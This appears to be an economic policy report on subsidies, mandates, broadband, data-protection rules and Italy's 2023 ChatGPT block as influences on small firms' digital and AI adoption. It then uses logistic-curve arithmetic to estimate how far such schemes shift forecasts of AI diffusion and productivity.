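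DIGITAL SME says that the share of Spanish small and medium-sized firms with basic digital technology reached 75.4%, growing by 11.6% a year, compared with an EU average of 11%. At the average rate, Spain would have reached about 75.0%, so its faster growth added about 0.4 percentage points in a year. This followed a programme that gave vouchers to roughly a quarter of the country's businesses. France, Austria and Portugal, which DIGITAL SME also cites as examples to follow, grew at about the average rate.

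The comparison may understate the effect of vouchers. The EU average includes the countries with vouchers, and Spain might have fallen behind without its scheme. The measure also usually leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which received many of the Spanish vouchers. But if vouchers had greatly sped up the spread of digital technology, these countries would probably have pulled further ahead of the average.

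DIGITAL SME's own examples also support part of the Italian argument. Portugal combines vouchers with training and coaching, Austria subsidises an assessment before the investment, and Denmark pays for consultants. These examples are weak support for vouchers alone, though the proposal does mention advisers who could help firms choose from a catalogue of European products.

The proposal differs most from the Bank of Italy's in scale. The EU has about 26 million small and medium-sized businesses. Subsidising a quarter of them at Spain's average of about €3,570 each would cost roughly €23 billion, and the Spanish surveys suggest that much of that money would go to purchases businesses would have made later anyway.

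A strict preference for European products would also exclude the AI assistants that many small firms already know, because the most widely used ones are American. Britain's software voucher also excluded familiar tools. A looser rule would let firms buy European applications that run on American models, but much of the money would then still go to the companies the rule is meant to avoid. If a firm used its voucher to switch from an American assistant to a European one, it would count as a new customer for a European product, but the number of firms using AI would stay the same.

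The OECD's *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom* falls between the two positions. It proposes an introductory AI package for small firms and, drawing on South Korea's example, a neutral catalogue of approved products, help with choosing, and small grants paid in stages as firms prove they are using the product. Paying for proven use is better than paying for purchases, because a supplier gains less from selling software that nobody uses. But Korea's average project cost the state about US$190,000, so its results are weak evidence about small grants. Britain has already tried a catalogue with a half-price voucher, and few firms used it.

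## Rules, networks and bans that changed the speed of adoption

Britain's accelerator, the largest of the AI schemes, will probably reach only about one small business in a hundred. A government can also change how fast a technology spreads by requiring firms to use it, building the network it runs on, or restricting it. These policies affect every firm in a place at once, so they don't depend on owners hearing about a scheme and finding time to apply. They can also be easier to evaluate, because researchers can often compare the affected firms with unaffected ones just across the border.

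### Compulsory electronic invoices in the Basque Country

From 2021 the tax authorities in Spain's Basque provinces introduced TicketBAI, which requires firms to issue invoices with certified software. The software gives each invoice a unique code and immediately sends a copy to the tax authority. Firms that joined early got tax breaks, and those that hadn't joined when the rule became compulsory faced penalties. In Biscay, one of the provinces, early adopters could cut their taxable income by up to 15%, according to the OECD. The rule became compulsory there for large companies in January 2024, with smaller firms and the self-employed to follow by the end of 2026.

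*Digitalization and credit markets* (Casado, Giometti and colleagues, 2026) compares firms in Biscay and Álava with firms in four neighbouring provinces that had no such rule. It uses difference-in-differences on more than 550,000 loans to almost 25,000 small and medium-sized firms from January 2021 to December 2024. It focuses on credit because many small firms borrow against unpaid invoices, and a certified invoice is much harder to fake or alter.

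Total lending didn't change, but banks moved some of it from one group of firms to another. Firms that already borrowed against invoices got about 1.1% more credit, and the cost of their invoice-based credit fell by about 2.6%, which would lower a 5% interest rate to about 4.9%. Firms that didn't borrow this way had to install the software, yet they got about 1.4% less credit and paid more for it. Casado and colleagues conclude that banks favoured borrowers whose risk they could now judge better.

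The Basque rule must have raised the number of firms using electronic invoicing, because firms that don't use it are breaking the law. By contrast, only 15% of the firms with three to nine employees that used one of Spain's vouchers got electronic invoicing through it. But much of the Basque gain may have come from firms switching earlier. Spain plans a national system, VeriFactu, for January 2027, so many Basque firms would have had to change their invoicing within a few years anyway.

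No published study appears to measure whether the rule led firms to adopt other technology. The closest evidence is about the loans: firms that already borrowed against invoices became more likely to take out new loans of this kind, but other firms didn't start, even though they now had the certified invoices that lenders like. The rule seems to have led to further changes only where firms already had a use for those invoices.

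The study covers both voluntary and compulsory adoption. Many small firms in Biscay may still have been free to choose whether to join when the data ended. The effects on credit began in the voluntary phase, when firms joined for the tax break, but grew once the rule became compulsory.

### What a mandate costs firms that gain nothing

A firm can refuse a voucher but not a mandate. Suppose 1,000 firms could buy the £2,000 product from the voucher example. The benefit would be £3,000 each for 300 of them, £1,500 each for another 200, and only £500 each for the other 500.

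| Policy | Firms that buy | Benefit minus cost | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | £300,000 | £0 |
| £1,000 voucher | 500 | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Mandate | 1,000 | −£550,000 | £0 |

The mandate leaves the economy £850,000 worse off than no policy, and 700 firms pay for that. It makes sense only if other people gain more than £850,000 from those firms' adoption. It looks like the best policy if you count only adopters and public spending, because it achieves full adoption and costs the government almost nothing.

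Small firms also pay more per worker. If the product costs every firm £2,000, the four-person joinery pays £500 per worker and a firm with 100 staff pays £20. Biscay's rule covers companies of every size and all self-employed people.

The best argument for a mandate is that some technologies are worth little until most firms use them. A wholesaler can't stop typing in invoices if half its suppliers still send paper. A subsidy that reaches a tenth of firms barely helps, whereas a rule can solve the problem by a set date. This argument applies well to electronic invoices but not to an AI assistant that drafts emails, which works just as well if no other firm has one.

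A tax authority may also gain if firms find it harder to hide sales. But Casado and colleagues found no sign that reported revenue rose more in the Basque provinces than in the neighbouring ones. They didn't measure what the software cost firms or how much time it took, so their study can't show whether the rule was worthwhile overall.

### Broadband and the firms that used it

Cheaper networks let firms decide for themselves whether to adopt. Norway's government rolled out broadband on a limited budget, so some areas got access years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used these differences to study firms and their workers, and found that skilled workers became more productive and did better in the labour market, while unskilled workers did worse. It suggests that broadband helped people whose jobs involve analysis and problem-solving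 and replaced some routine work. Britain's computer write-off had a similar effect on pay.

Comparing whole areas can mislead if the first ones to get broadband were already doing better. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis found in *Broadband Infrastructure, ICT use and Firm Performance* that the dates when British telephone exchanges got broadband couldn't support a fair comparison, because the exchanges weren't upgraded in random order.

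They used cable length instead. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and slowed down noticeably once the cable from the exchange was longer than about 2 kilometres. Two firms in the same town could therefore have quite different connections for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. They mapped the cable distance to 1.66 million postcodes and compared firms in 2000. To keep the comparison fair, they used only a fifth of the country's exchanges.

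Better connections first increased firms' use of a technology they already had. Firms with better connections had more PCs per employee, but they were no more likely to use enterprise resource planning software, which required a harder change to their core systems. Some evidence suggests that firms with many PCs adopted this software later, when it had become more secure and reliable.

Computing raised firms' sales and employment, especially at small firms, but not their productivity. Firms with more PCs also used web design software more and hired more programmers, which suggests they were reaching new customers rather than making the same things more cheaply.

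The same three economists had studied firms on either side of a boundary in the north-east of England, where one group of exchanges got broadband early. The first version of the study, *The (Fuzzy) Digital Divide* (2014), found no significant effect on firms' performance. The published version, *The (fuzzy) digital divide* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2023), used such boundaries across the UK and found that broadband made firms bigger, particularly in cities and knowledge-intensive industries. Neither version found a gain in labour productivity. The effect on size is therefore less certain than the lack of an effect on productivity.

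Britain later paid network companies to take faster broadband to places they had passed over. The *Superfast Broadband Programme Evaluation* (2025), from Building Digital UK (BDUK), the government agency in charge, covers the third phase, which began in 2016 with more than £1 billion of public money. Unusually, it reports how additionality changed over time. A year after an upgrade, 81% of the premises would still have lacked faster broadband without the programme. By the fourth year the figure was 49%, because commercial networks would have reached many of the others by then.

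This is the same pattern as in the thousand-voucher example, but with real data. If additionality fell steadily, 100 upgraded premises gained a combined total of about 255 years of faster coverage over four years, out of a possible 400.

The fastest connections people bought became much faster, but average speeds rose only a little, so mainly a few keen customers had used the new coverage to upgrade by September 2021. Most of that coverage was less than three years old by then, and BDUK thinks it is too early to judge take-up.

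Turnover per worker rose by 0.42% at firms in the upgraded areas but by only 0.17% at those that hadn't moved, so part of the local gain came from firms moving in. The third phase produced an estimated £8.4 million of national productivity gains up to 2021, or about £29 for each of the 292,618 premises upgraded. The public cost was £1,270 per additional premises. The evaluation still finds that benefits exceeded costs, but it includes social benefits, which must make up most of the total.

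An Ipsos MORI analysis of the earlier phases helps explain why businesses gained so little. About 93% of the upgraded premises were homes. Firms in upgraded postcodes sold more, but their rivals lost market share, so the effect on the national economy was probably close to zero.

### How data protection law changed the use of data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what firms can do with personal data and makes them document how they handle it. It made data, a main input to cloud computing and AI, more expensive, though it was not a technology policy.

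*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used cloud computing records to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the EU's data privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Relative to the US firms, EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, so they held about 13% less data for each unit of computing. The fall was gradual, reaching about 35% after seven quarters, according to *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that published the paper.

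Processing fell along with storage because firms mostly use the two together. A shop that stops keeping its customers' purchase histories has no reason to pay for computing to analyse them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the price of data. Since data are a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. For a firm with costs of €1 million a year, that is €1,000 to €6,000.

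The comparison could understate the law's effect, because US firms with European customers also had to obey it, or overstate the effect if EU firms moved data from the cloud to their own servers. The records cover firms that were using the cloud, so they show that the law reduced how much those firms used it, but not how many firms never started. Some of the drop in storage may also be harmless, because the law was meant to stop firms keeping personal data they didn't need.

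Small firms seem to have borne more of the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites an estimate by Frey and Presidente that the law cut technology firms' profits by 2.1%. It concludes that the burden fell on small firms and that large ones benefited as markets became more concentrated. As with a mandate, small firms are at a disadvantage because writing a privacy policy costs about as much for ten customers as for ten thousand. The review recommends India's approach, which keeps the heaviest duties for the largest users of data.

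Small websites also lost more visitors than most. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and found that weekly visits had fallen by 4.9% three months after the law took effect and by 10% after eighteen months, though nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits. The losses grew as regulators enforced the law, not when the compliance deadline passed. Mandates may likewise change little if nobody enforces them.

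The GDPR and Britain's equipment allowance both reduced the use of cloud services, though neither was meant to. These cases show that policy can change the speed of adoption, which counts against the view that diffusion simply takes its own course.

A subsidy may not speed up adoption by as much as the GDPR slowed it. The GDPR raised the cost of data for every firm that held any, including the keenest users, who account for most of the use, while Britain's software voucher reached hardly any of the firms it was meant for. To match the GDPR's reach, a government would have to lower the cost for every firm, for instance by removing a rule that raises it. Undoing a 22% price rise would cut the price of data by about 18% for every firm, and none would have to apply. But people whose data firms hold would lose some protection, and no measure of adoption includes that loss.

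### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT under the GDPR, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. Rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stayed available throughout.

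Software developers are easy to study because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that records each change to a program. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, then recovered.

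That figure is weaker than it sounds because the drop amounts to about a dozen releases a day. Only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day, and the sample had fewer than a thousand of them in Italy. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation.

The two economists have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which follows more than 36,000 users and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. It finds no significant effect on overall output. There is weak evidence that experienced developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, and project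 owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT gave beginners code with faults they couldn't spot. The models of early 2023 were far worse at coding than today's, so this result is a poor guide to what a block would do now.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, reaches a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut output, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. It also cut developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In this study, beginners' output depended most on ChatGPT.

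Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the time covered, since work already under way can hide a loss for a few days. That is plausible, and their estimate is probably the better guide to a lasting block. But over a longer period, it is more likely that something else affected Italy and not the other two countries. Both studies count activity, which isn't the same as useful software. If output does track activity, a 6.4% loss over four weeks is a little more than one working day lost per developer.

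People looked for ways round the block almost at once. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and the increase faded over three days. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9% through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the early fall in releases came from developers spending time on these workarounds. The searches don't prove that people got back in, but the drop in interest within days is consistent with most of them having found a way.

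Evidence from other countries also suggests that individuals can get past a restriction. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated ChatGPT use in scientific papers and found that it was generally higher in countries where the service was prohibited. It found no evidence that use there would have been higher still without the restriction. Scientists are a special case because they tend to be good with computers and many need help writing in English.

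Employees of financial firms seem to have been less able than freelancers to get around the block, perhaps because many companies forbid VPNs on work computers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

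The block's cost to companies is hard to judge from share prices. An earlier version of the same study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. Four weeks of lost work can't explain that gap, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared a longer block or stricter rules, or something else may have affected the same firms.

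The block therefore reduced the intensity of use for a few weeks, and probably the number of users at firms that enforced it. None of these studies follows users for more than about a month after the block ended, so they can't show whether any firm delayed a larger project. A lasting ban would probably slow AI in small firms most by holding up these larger projects. An owner can use a chatbot through a VPN to draft a letter, but a firm that wants to connect AI to its orders and accounts needs a contract with a supplier, and no supplier can openly sell a service that the regulator has blocked.

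## What the programmes imply for forecasts of AI diffusion

A subsidy's effect on a forecast depends on how fast firms would adopt the technology without it. If the share of firms using a technology rises by half a percentage point a year, a scheme that adds two points puts adoption four years ahead. If the share rises by 20 points a year, the same scheme puts adoption about five weeks ahead. For AI, the share is rising by roughly 8 points a year in the United States and 11 in Germany.

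### How many firms use AI now

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms with at least one employee whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau then reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

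European statistics offices survey firms once a year and usually leave out those with fewer than ten employees. The German figures come from *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) by Destatis, the national statistics office, and the breakdown by size from Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026). The figures for Latvia, where few firms used AI until recently, come from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated the US figures by size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* by averaging six surveys from the Bureau's data.

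| Country | All firms, 2025 | All firms, 2026 | Small firms, 2026 | Large firms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 25% | 21% to 24% | 41% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 33% | 73% |
| Latvia | 12% | 19% | 15% | 63% |

The US column for small firms covers those with fewer than 50 employees. Among these, firms with one to four employees are slightly ahead of those with five to 19. Growth among the smallest firms came late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose only among firms with 20 or more staff between December 2025 and May 2026. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), a paper for the chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms in Europe were also behind large ones in every country it covered from 2021 to 2025.

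In Finland, one of the leaders in AI adoption, 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

Other sources give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) found from payment data that more than half of US businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. A European Commission survey found that 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI, but it also counted algorithmic management, software that directs or monitors staff (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026).

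Estimates of AI adoption differ in which firms they cover, who answers, and what counts as use. A forecaster who takes an early figure from one source and a later figure from another can therefore arrive at almost any rate of diffusion.

### Any use and intensive use

Most firms that use AI don't use it much. Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, gave the clearest figures in May 2026, in Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026). About 30% of Italian firms used AI, but only about 5% used it intensively. Most of the rest kept to simple applications that help individual employees without changing how the business works. (Eurostat's figure for Italy in 2025 was 16%, from a different survey, against an EU average of 20%.)

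The US evidence is similar. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in only one to three of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Two thirds used it only to help staff with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years.

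Price explains little of the recent growth in AI use. In Germany, six in ten firms in industry and related services now use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, but many of them use only free tools (Engels and Scheufen, 2026, *KI in Unternehmen*). Adopting a system that reads the firm's own orders is different from using a free chatbot and needs a separate forecast.

### How forecasters estimate the speed

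The simplest method is to fit an S-shaped curve to past adoption and extend it. The usual choice is the logistic curve. It assumes that the odds of adoption, meaning the number of adopters for each firm that hasn't adopted, grow by a constant percentage:

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(rt)

Here p₀ is the share of firms using the technology at the start, p is the share after t years, and r is the growth rate. At 20% adoption, one firm uses the technology for every four that don't, so the odds are 0.25. With r = 0.4, the odds rise by 49% a year and reach 0.37 after one year, which means 27% of firms have adopted.

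Fitting this curve to the official figures gives a growth rate of about 0.50 a year in the United States, 0.51 in Germany and 0.49 in Latvia, even though their adoption levels differ widely. Finland's rate is about 0.7. These rates are based on a single year of data and assume that every firm eventually adopts AI.

The American figure also matches earlier data. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the Census Bureau's original question, which asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, gave 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. That again implies a rate of about 0.5 a year. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18%. Fitting one curve through both periods gives a rate of 0.7, at which half of US firms would use AI by about May 2028. At a rate of 0.5, they would reach that level around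 the end of 2028. The mistake moves the forecast by about seven months, almost as much as a very large subsidy scheme would.

Another method is to forecast from how fast older technologies spread. In the best-known work, from 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster. But these lags measure when a technology reaches a country, and in most of the world anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the lags between rich and poor countries had shrunk while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. History is therefore a better guide to how intensively firms will use AI than to when it will arrive.

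Firms' own plans are a third guide. US firms' plans in early 2026 implied that about 22% would be using AI by the autumn, and nearly 25% were. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) found that about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024 and nearly 30% planned to adopt it within two years. If the Bank of Italy's later survey is comparable, about 20 points of that planned adoption had happened by early 2026. Plans seem to be a fair guide to the next year or two, but not to 2034.

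### From adoption to productivity

Economists who forecast productivity need to know what adoption is worth as well as how fast it happens. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate three quantities for each sector and multiply them:

- how much AI improves performance on a task it can help with, which they set at 30% from experiments with workers
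- the share of the sector's tasks that AI can help with, from 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction and from 50% to 80% in finance and other knowledge services
- the share of firms that use AI regularly in core business functions

With round numbers, if 40% of tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8%. Spread over ten years, that is about half a percentage point a year.

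Filippucci and colleagues use three historical curves to project the share of firms that will use AI. Their slow scenario follows electricity, the medium one follows computers and the internet, and the fast one follows mobile phones. Across these scenarios, adoption by 2034 reaches 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the UK, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. Part of the range in productivity gains arises because the medium and fast scenarios also assume more capable software.

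Panetta gives similar figures for Italy, with 0.2 points a year if adoption is slow and more than 1 point if it is fast and wide. After ten years, output per worker would be 2% higher in the slow case and over 10% higher in the fast one. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their own firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a point a year.

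The fast scenario may underestimate how quickly AI will spread. The closest US measure of AI use in core functions is the old survey question about producing goods or services, to which about 10% of firms answered yes in late 2025. If that share kept growing at a logistic rate of 0.5 a year, it would pass 60% in early 2031, more than three years ahead of the scenario. Growth could well slow before then, since many firms make little use of any technology. The scenario's productivity assumptions may also be too cautious. They start from what language models could do in 2023, and Panetta notes that AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself.

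Italy's expected productivity growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year higher in the fast scenario than in the slow one, and at least 0.8 points higher on Panetta's figures. But the scenarios reflect how fast firms took up other technologies, which they did for many reasons, so the difference isn't an estimate of what policy can achieve.

### What a subsidy adds to the curve

In an illustrative country, 20% of firms use AI and the growth rate is 0.4 a year. A scheme supports 5% of all firms, and 40% of the adoption it pays for would not have happened otherwise, so adoption rises by 2 points to 22%. The odds of adoption rise from 0.25 to 0.282, an increase of 12.8%. Without the scheme, that increase would have taken 0.30 years, so the scheme puts the country 3.6 months ahead.

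A scheme that supports 15% of firms with the same additionality adds 6 percentage points to adoption and puts the country about ten months ahead. At the fitted growth rate of 0.5, the gains shrink to about three and eight months. A subsidy saves less time when diffusion is faster, because firms would have reached the same level sooner without it.

The table varies the assumptions. Continued use is the share of the additional adopters that still use AI once the support ends.

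| Share of firms supported | Additionality | Continued use | Points added | Months ahead, r = 0.4 | Months ahead, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 40% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 40% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 80% | 100% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 10% | 100% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 40% | 50% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 15% | 40% | 100% | 6.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |

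The three assumptions are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them lowers the result. A scheme that supports 15% of firms with 10% additionality has less effect than one that supports 5% of firms with 40% additionality, and it costs three times as much if each firm gets the same amount.

Assuming that all firms eventually adopt makes little difference to the estimate. If the ceiling is 60%, the curve that fits the US data has a growth rate of about 0.6, and 2 extra percentage points still bring adoption forward by about three months, because both curves have to pass through the same recent figures. The time gained is roughly the points added divided by the points adoption is already gaining each year. For 2 points, that is about three months in the United States, where the share rises by 8 points a year, and about six weeks in Finland, where it rises by 17.

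Estimates based on real programmes range from a lead of half a day to one of 15 months. An AI scheme with the take-up of Britain's software voucher and the 75% additionality its users reported would put the country six days ahead of where it would be without the scheme. South Korea's AI vouchers, even with full additionality, would give a lead of about half a day. An AI scheme as large as Spain's Kit Digital, with additionality like that implied by its users' answers, would add about 12 percentage points to adoption and put the country 15 months ahead at first. That lead would shrink to about four months once the firms that would have bought AI later anyway had done so.

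Even the Spanish figure overstates the effect of a large scheme, because it assumes that firms use all the vouchers on the same day, when a scheme of that size takes years to deliver. If adoption started at 20% and grew at a logistic rate of 0.5 a year, it would reach 53% after three years without any help. By then, more than half of the firms applying for a voucher would probably already use AI, and 2 extra percentage points would speed up adoption by less than two months.

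### Whether the lead lasts

The figures above measure the lead on the day the scheme ends. How the lead changes after that depends on why adoption follows an S-curve.

In one account, firms copy each other. An owner sees AI working at a supplier and tries it, so each adopter makes further adoption more likely. If subsidised firms influence other firms as much as any adopter does, the subsidy moves the country further along the same adoption curve, and it stays the same number of months ahead of where it would have been without the subsidy. In percentage points, the lead grows at first and then narrows as both curves approach the ceiling.

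In another account, firms don't influence each other. AI gets better and cheaper every year, and each firm adopts it once it is worth the trouble. The lead in adoption that a subsidy creates then fades as the subsidised firms reach the point where they would have adopted anyway. It fades faster if the scheme attracted firms that were about to buy than if it attracted typical non-adopters.

The table follows a scheme that adds 2 percentage points to adoption when it stands at 20%, with a growth rate of 0.5. The last column assumes that, without the scheme, the extra firms would all have adopted within two years, at an even pace.

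| Years after the scheme | Lead if new adopters persuade others | Lead if typical firms adopt early and persuade nobody | Lead if firms were about to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In a country with a million firms, the scheme produces about 190,000 extra adopter-years if new adopters persuade others to adopt, 80,000 if they are typical firms that persuade nobody, and 20,000 if they were about to adopt anyway. An evaluator who counted adopters on the last day of the scheme would report 20,000 extra firms in all three cases.

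When a technology spreads quickly, many subsidised firms would soon have adopted it without the subsidy, even if the scheme reached only firms with no plans to buy. At the growth rate of 0.5 in the middle column, a quarter of non-adopters adopt within two years and about 70% within five.

Fitting a curve to adoption data can't settle whether copying or falling costs drive diffusion, since both can produce an S-curve. The evidence from the programmes suggests that the effect of a subsidy fades. Most Spanish voucher users said they would, or might, have bought something similar later without the voucher. The Italian experiment with managers' adoption plans offers some evidence of copying, but a firm that takes a free tool and barely uses it is unlikely to persuade others to adopt it. The figures in the persuasion column are therefore best treated as upper limits.

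### Why a forecaster might ignore subsidies

On these numbers, subsidies make little difference to forecasts of how many firms use AI. If the growth rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the date when half of US firms use AI could be as early as the spring of 2028 or as late as the summer of 2029. A scheme that reached one firm in 20 would move that date by two or three months, and no AI scheme so far has come close to reaching that many.

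The effect on productivity is smaller still. With the round numbers above, 2 extra points of intensive adoption raise output by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.24%. Over ten years, that adds about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth, or 3% of the gap between the governor's slow and fast scenarios. An extra 6 points of adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 9% of the gap. Both estimates assume that the extra firms use AI in their core work and would not have been using it in 2034 without the subsidy.

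Firms that receive small-business subsidies employ few people. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms use AI, and those firms employ 32% of workers. A forecast of output should use the share of workers. If the average firm has 20 employees and a scheme's additional adopters have four each, raising the share of firms that use AI by 2 percentage points raises the share of workers in such firms by only 0.4 points.

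Panetta, like the Bank of Italy's economists, prefers targeted help to generic subsidies and says promoting AI doesn't take large amounts of public funding.

### Where a subsidy could still matter

By the same arithmetic, a subsidy could bring adoption forward by longer in a group of firms that is adopting slowly. About 14% of US retailers used AI in May 2026, compared with 40% of firms in the information sector, and the Census Bureau found no significant growth in most sectors over the previous six months. If adoption among retailers were growing at a rate of only 0.2 a year, a scheme that added 6 percentage points would put them more than two years ahead. Reaching 15% of the firms in one trade would also cost a country far less than reaching 15% of all its firms.

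A trade may be slow to adopt AI because AI isn't worth much to it, and the same may be true of small firms in general. If small firms are following the same adoption curve as large firms, they are about 1.6 years behind in the United States, 3.3 years behind in Germany and 4.6 years behind in Latvia. A scheme that raised adoption among small German firms by 2 percentage points would cut about two months from that lag. But if adoption among small firms will level off at a lower rate, because a four-person workshop has fewer tasks for AI to do, there is no lag to close.

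Subsidies could speed up intensive use of AI more than use of any kind. With 5% of Italian firms using AI intensively, 2 extra percentage points would be a 40% increase. The governor gave no earlier figure, so the growth rate is a guess, but at a logistic growth rate of 0.5 a year, the 2 points would put intensive use almost nine months ahead. The same 2 points would put use of any kind only three months ahead if 20% of firms already used AI. Adding 6 points would put intensive use about 20 months ahead.

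To get those gains, a scheme has to turn firms into intensive users, which most schemes haven't tried to do. In the Digitrans trial, adding advice to a voucher raised the share of firms with sophisticated tools in at least three areas by 13 percentage points. If an AI scheme with advice had the same effect on intensive use and supported 5% of all firms, it would raise the share of intensive users by 0.65 percentage points and bring intensive use forward by about three months. An ordinary voucher scheme might bring the headline adoption rate forward by the same amount, but the productivity forecasts depend on intensive use. A scheme that only paid for chatbot subscriptions would not increase intensive use.

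The estimates here may be too low for a scheme built around a supply chain. Panetta argues that the benefits grow as adoption spreads from firms to their suppliers and customers. If that is right, helping 50 connected firms in one industry would do more than helping 50 scattered ones. No programme evaluation has measured this effect for AI.

### What to change in a forecast

A forecaster should model a subsidy as a one-off shift that moves the adoption curve earlier, and keep the growth rate unchanged. The shift in years is the percentage of firms supported, times the fraction of those that adopted because of the subsidy, times the fraction of those that keep using AI, divided by the percentage points that adoption gains each year. Raising the growth rate would assume that the scheme permanently speeds up adoption by every firm, including firms it did not reach. Starting from 20% adoption,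 raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 1 percentage point after one year but more than 4 after four years, far more than a small scheme could justify.

Forecasts should adjust only for changes in support. The growth that Germany and Finland recorded in 2026 already includes any effect of their existing support for firms, so adding that effect again would count it twice. Replacing one voucher with another of the same size shouldn't change the forecast, and closing a large scheme should lower it.

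A forecast needs an estimate of additionality for the same date. An estimate of 40% at six months is fine for predicting next year's adoption rate. For 2034, a reasonable default for ordinary AI tools is close to zero, since most firms that want them will have them by then. A higher figure is reasonable for a scheme with evidence that firms kept paying full price and that similar firms without help still hadn't adopted several years later.

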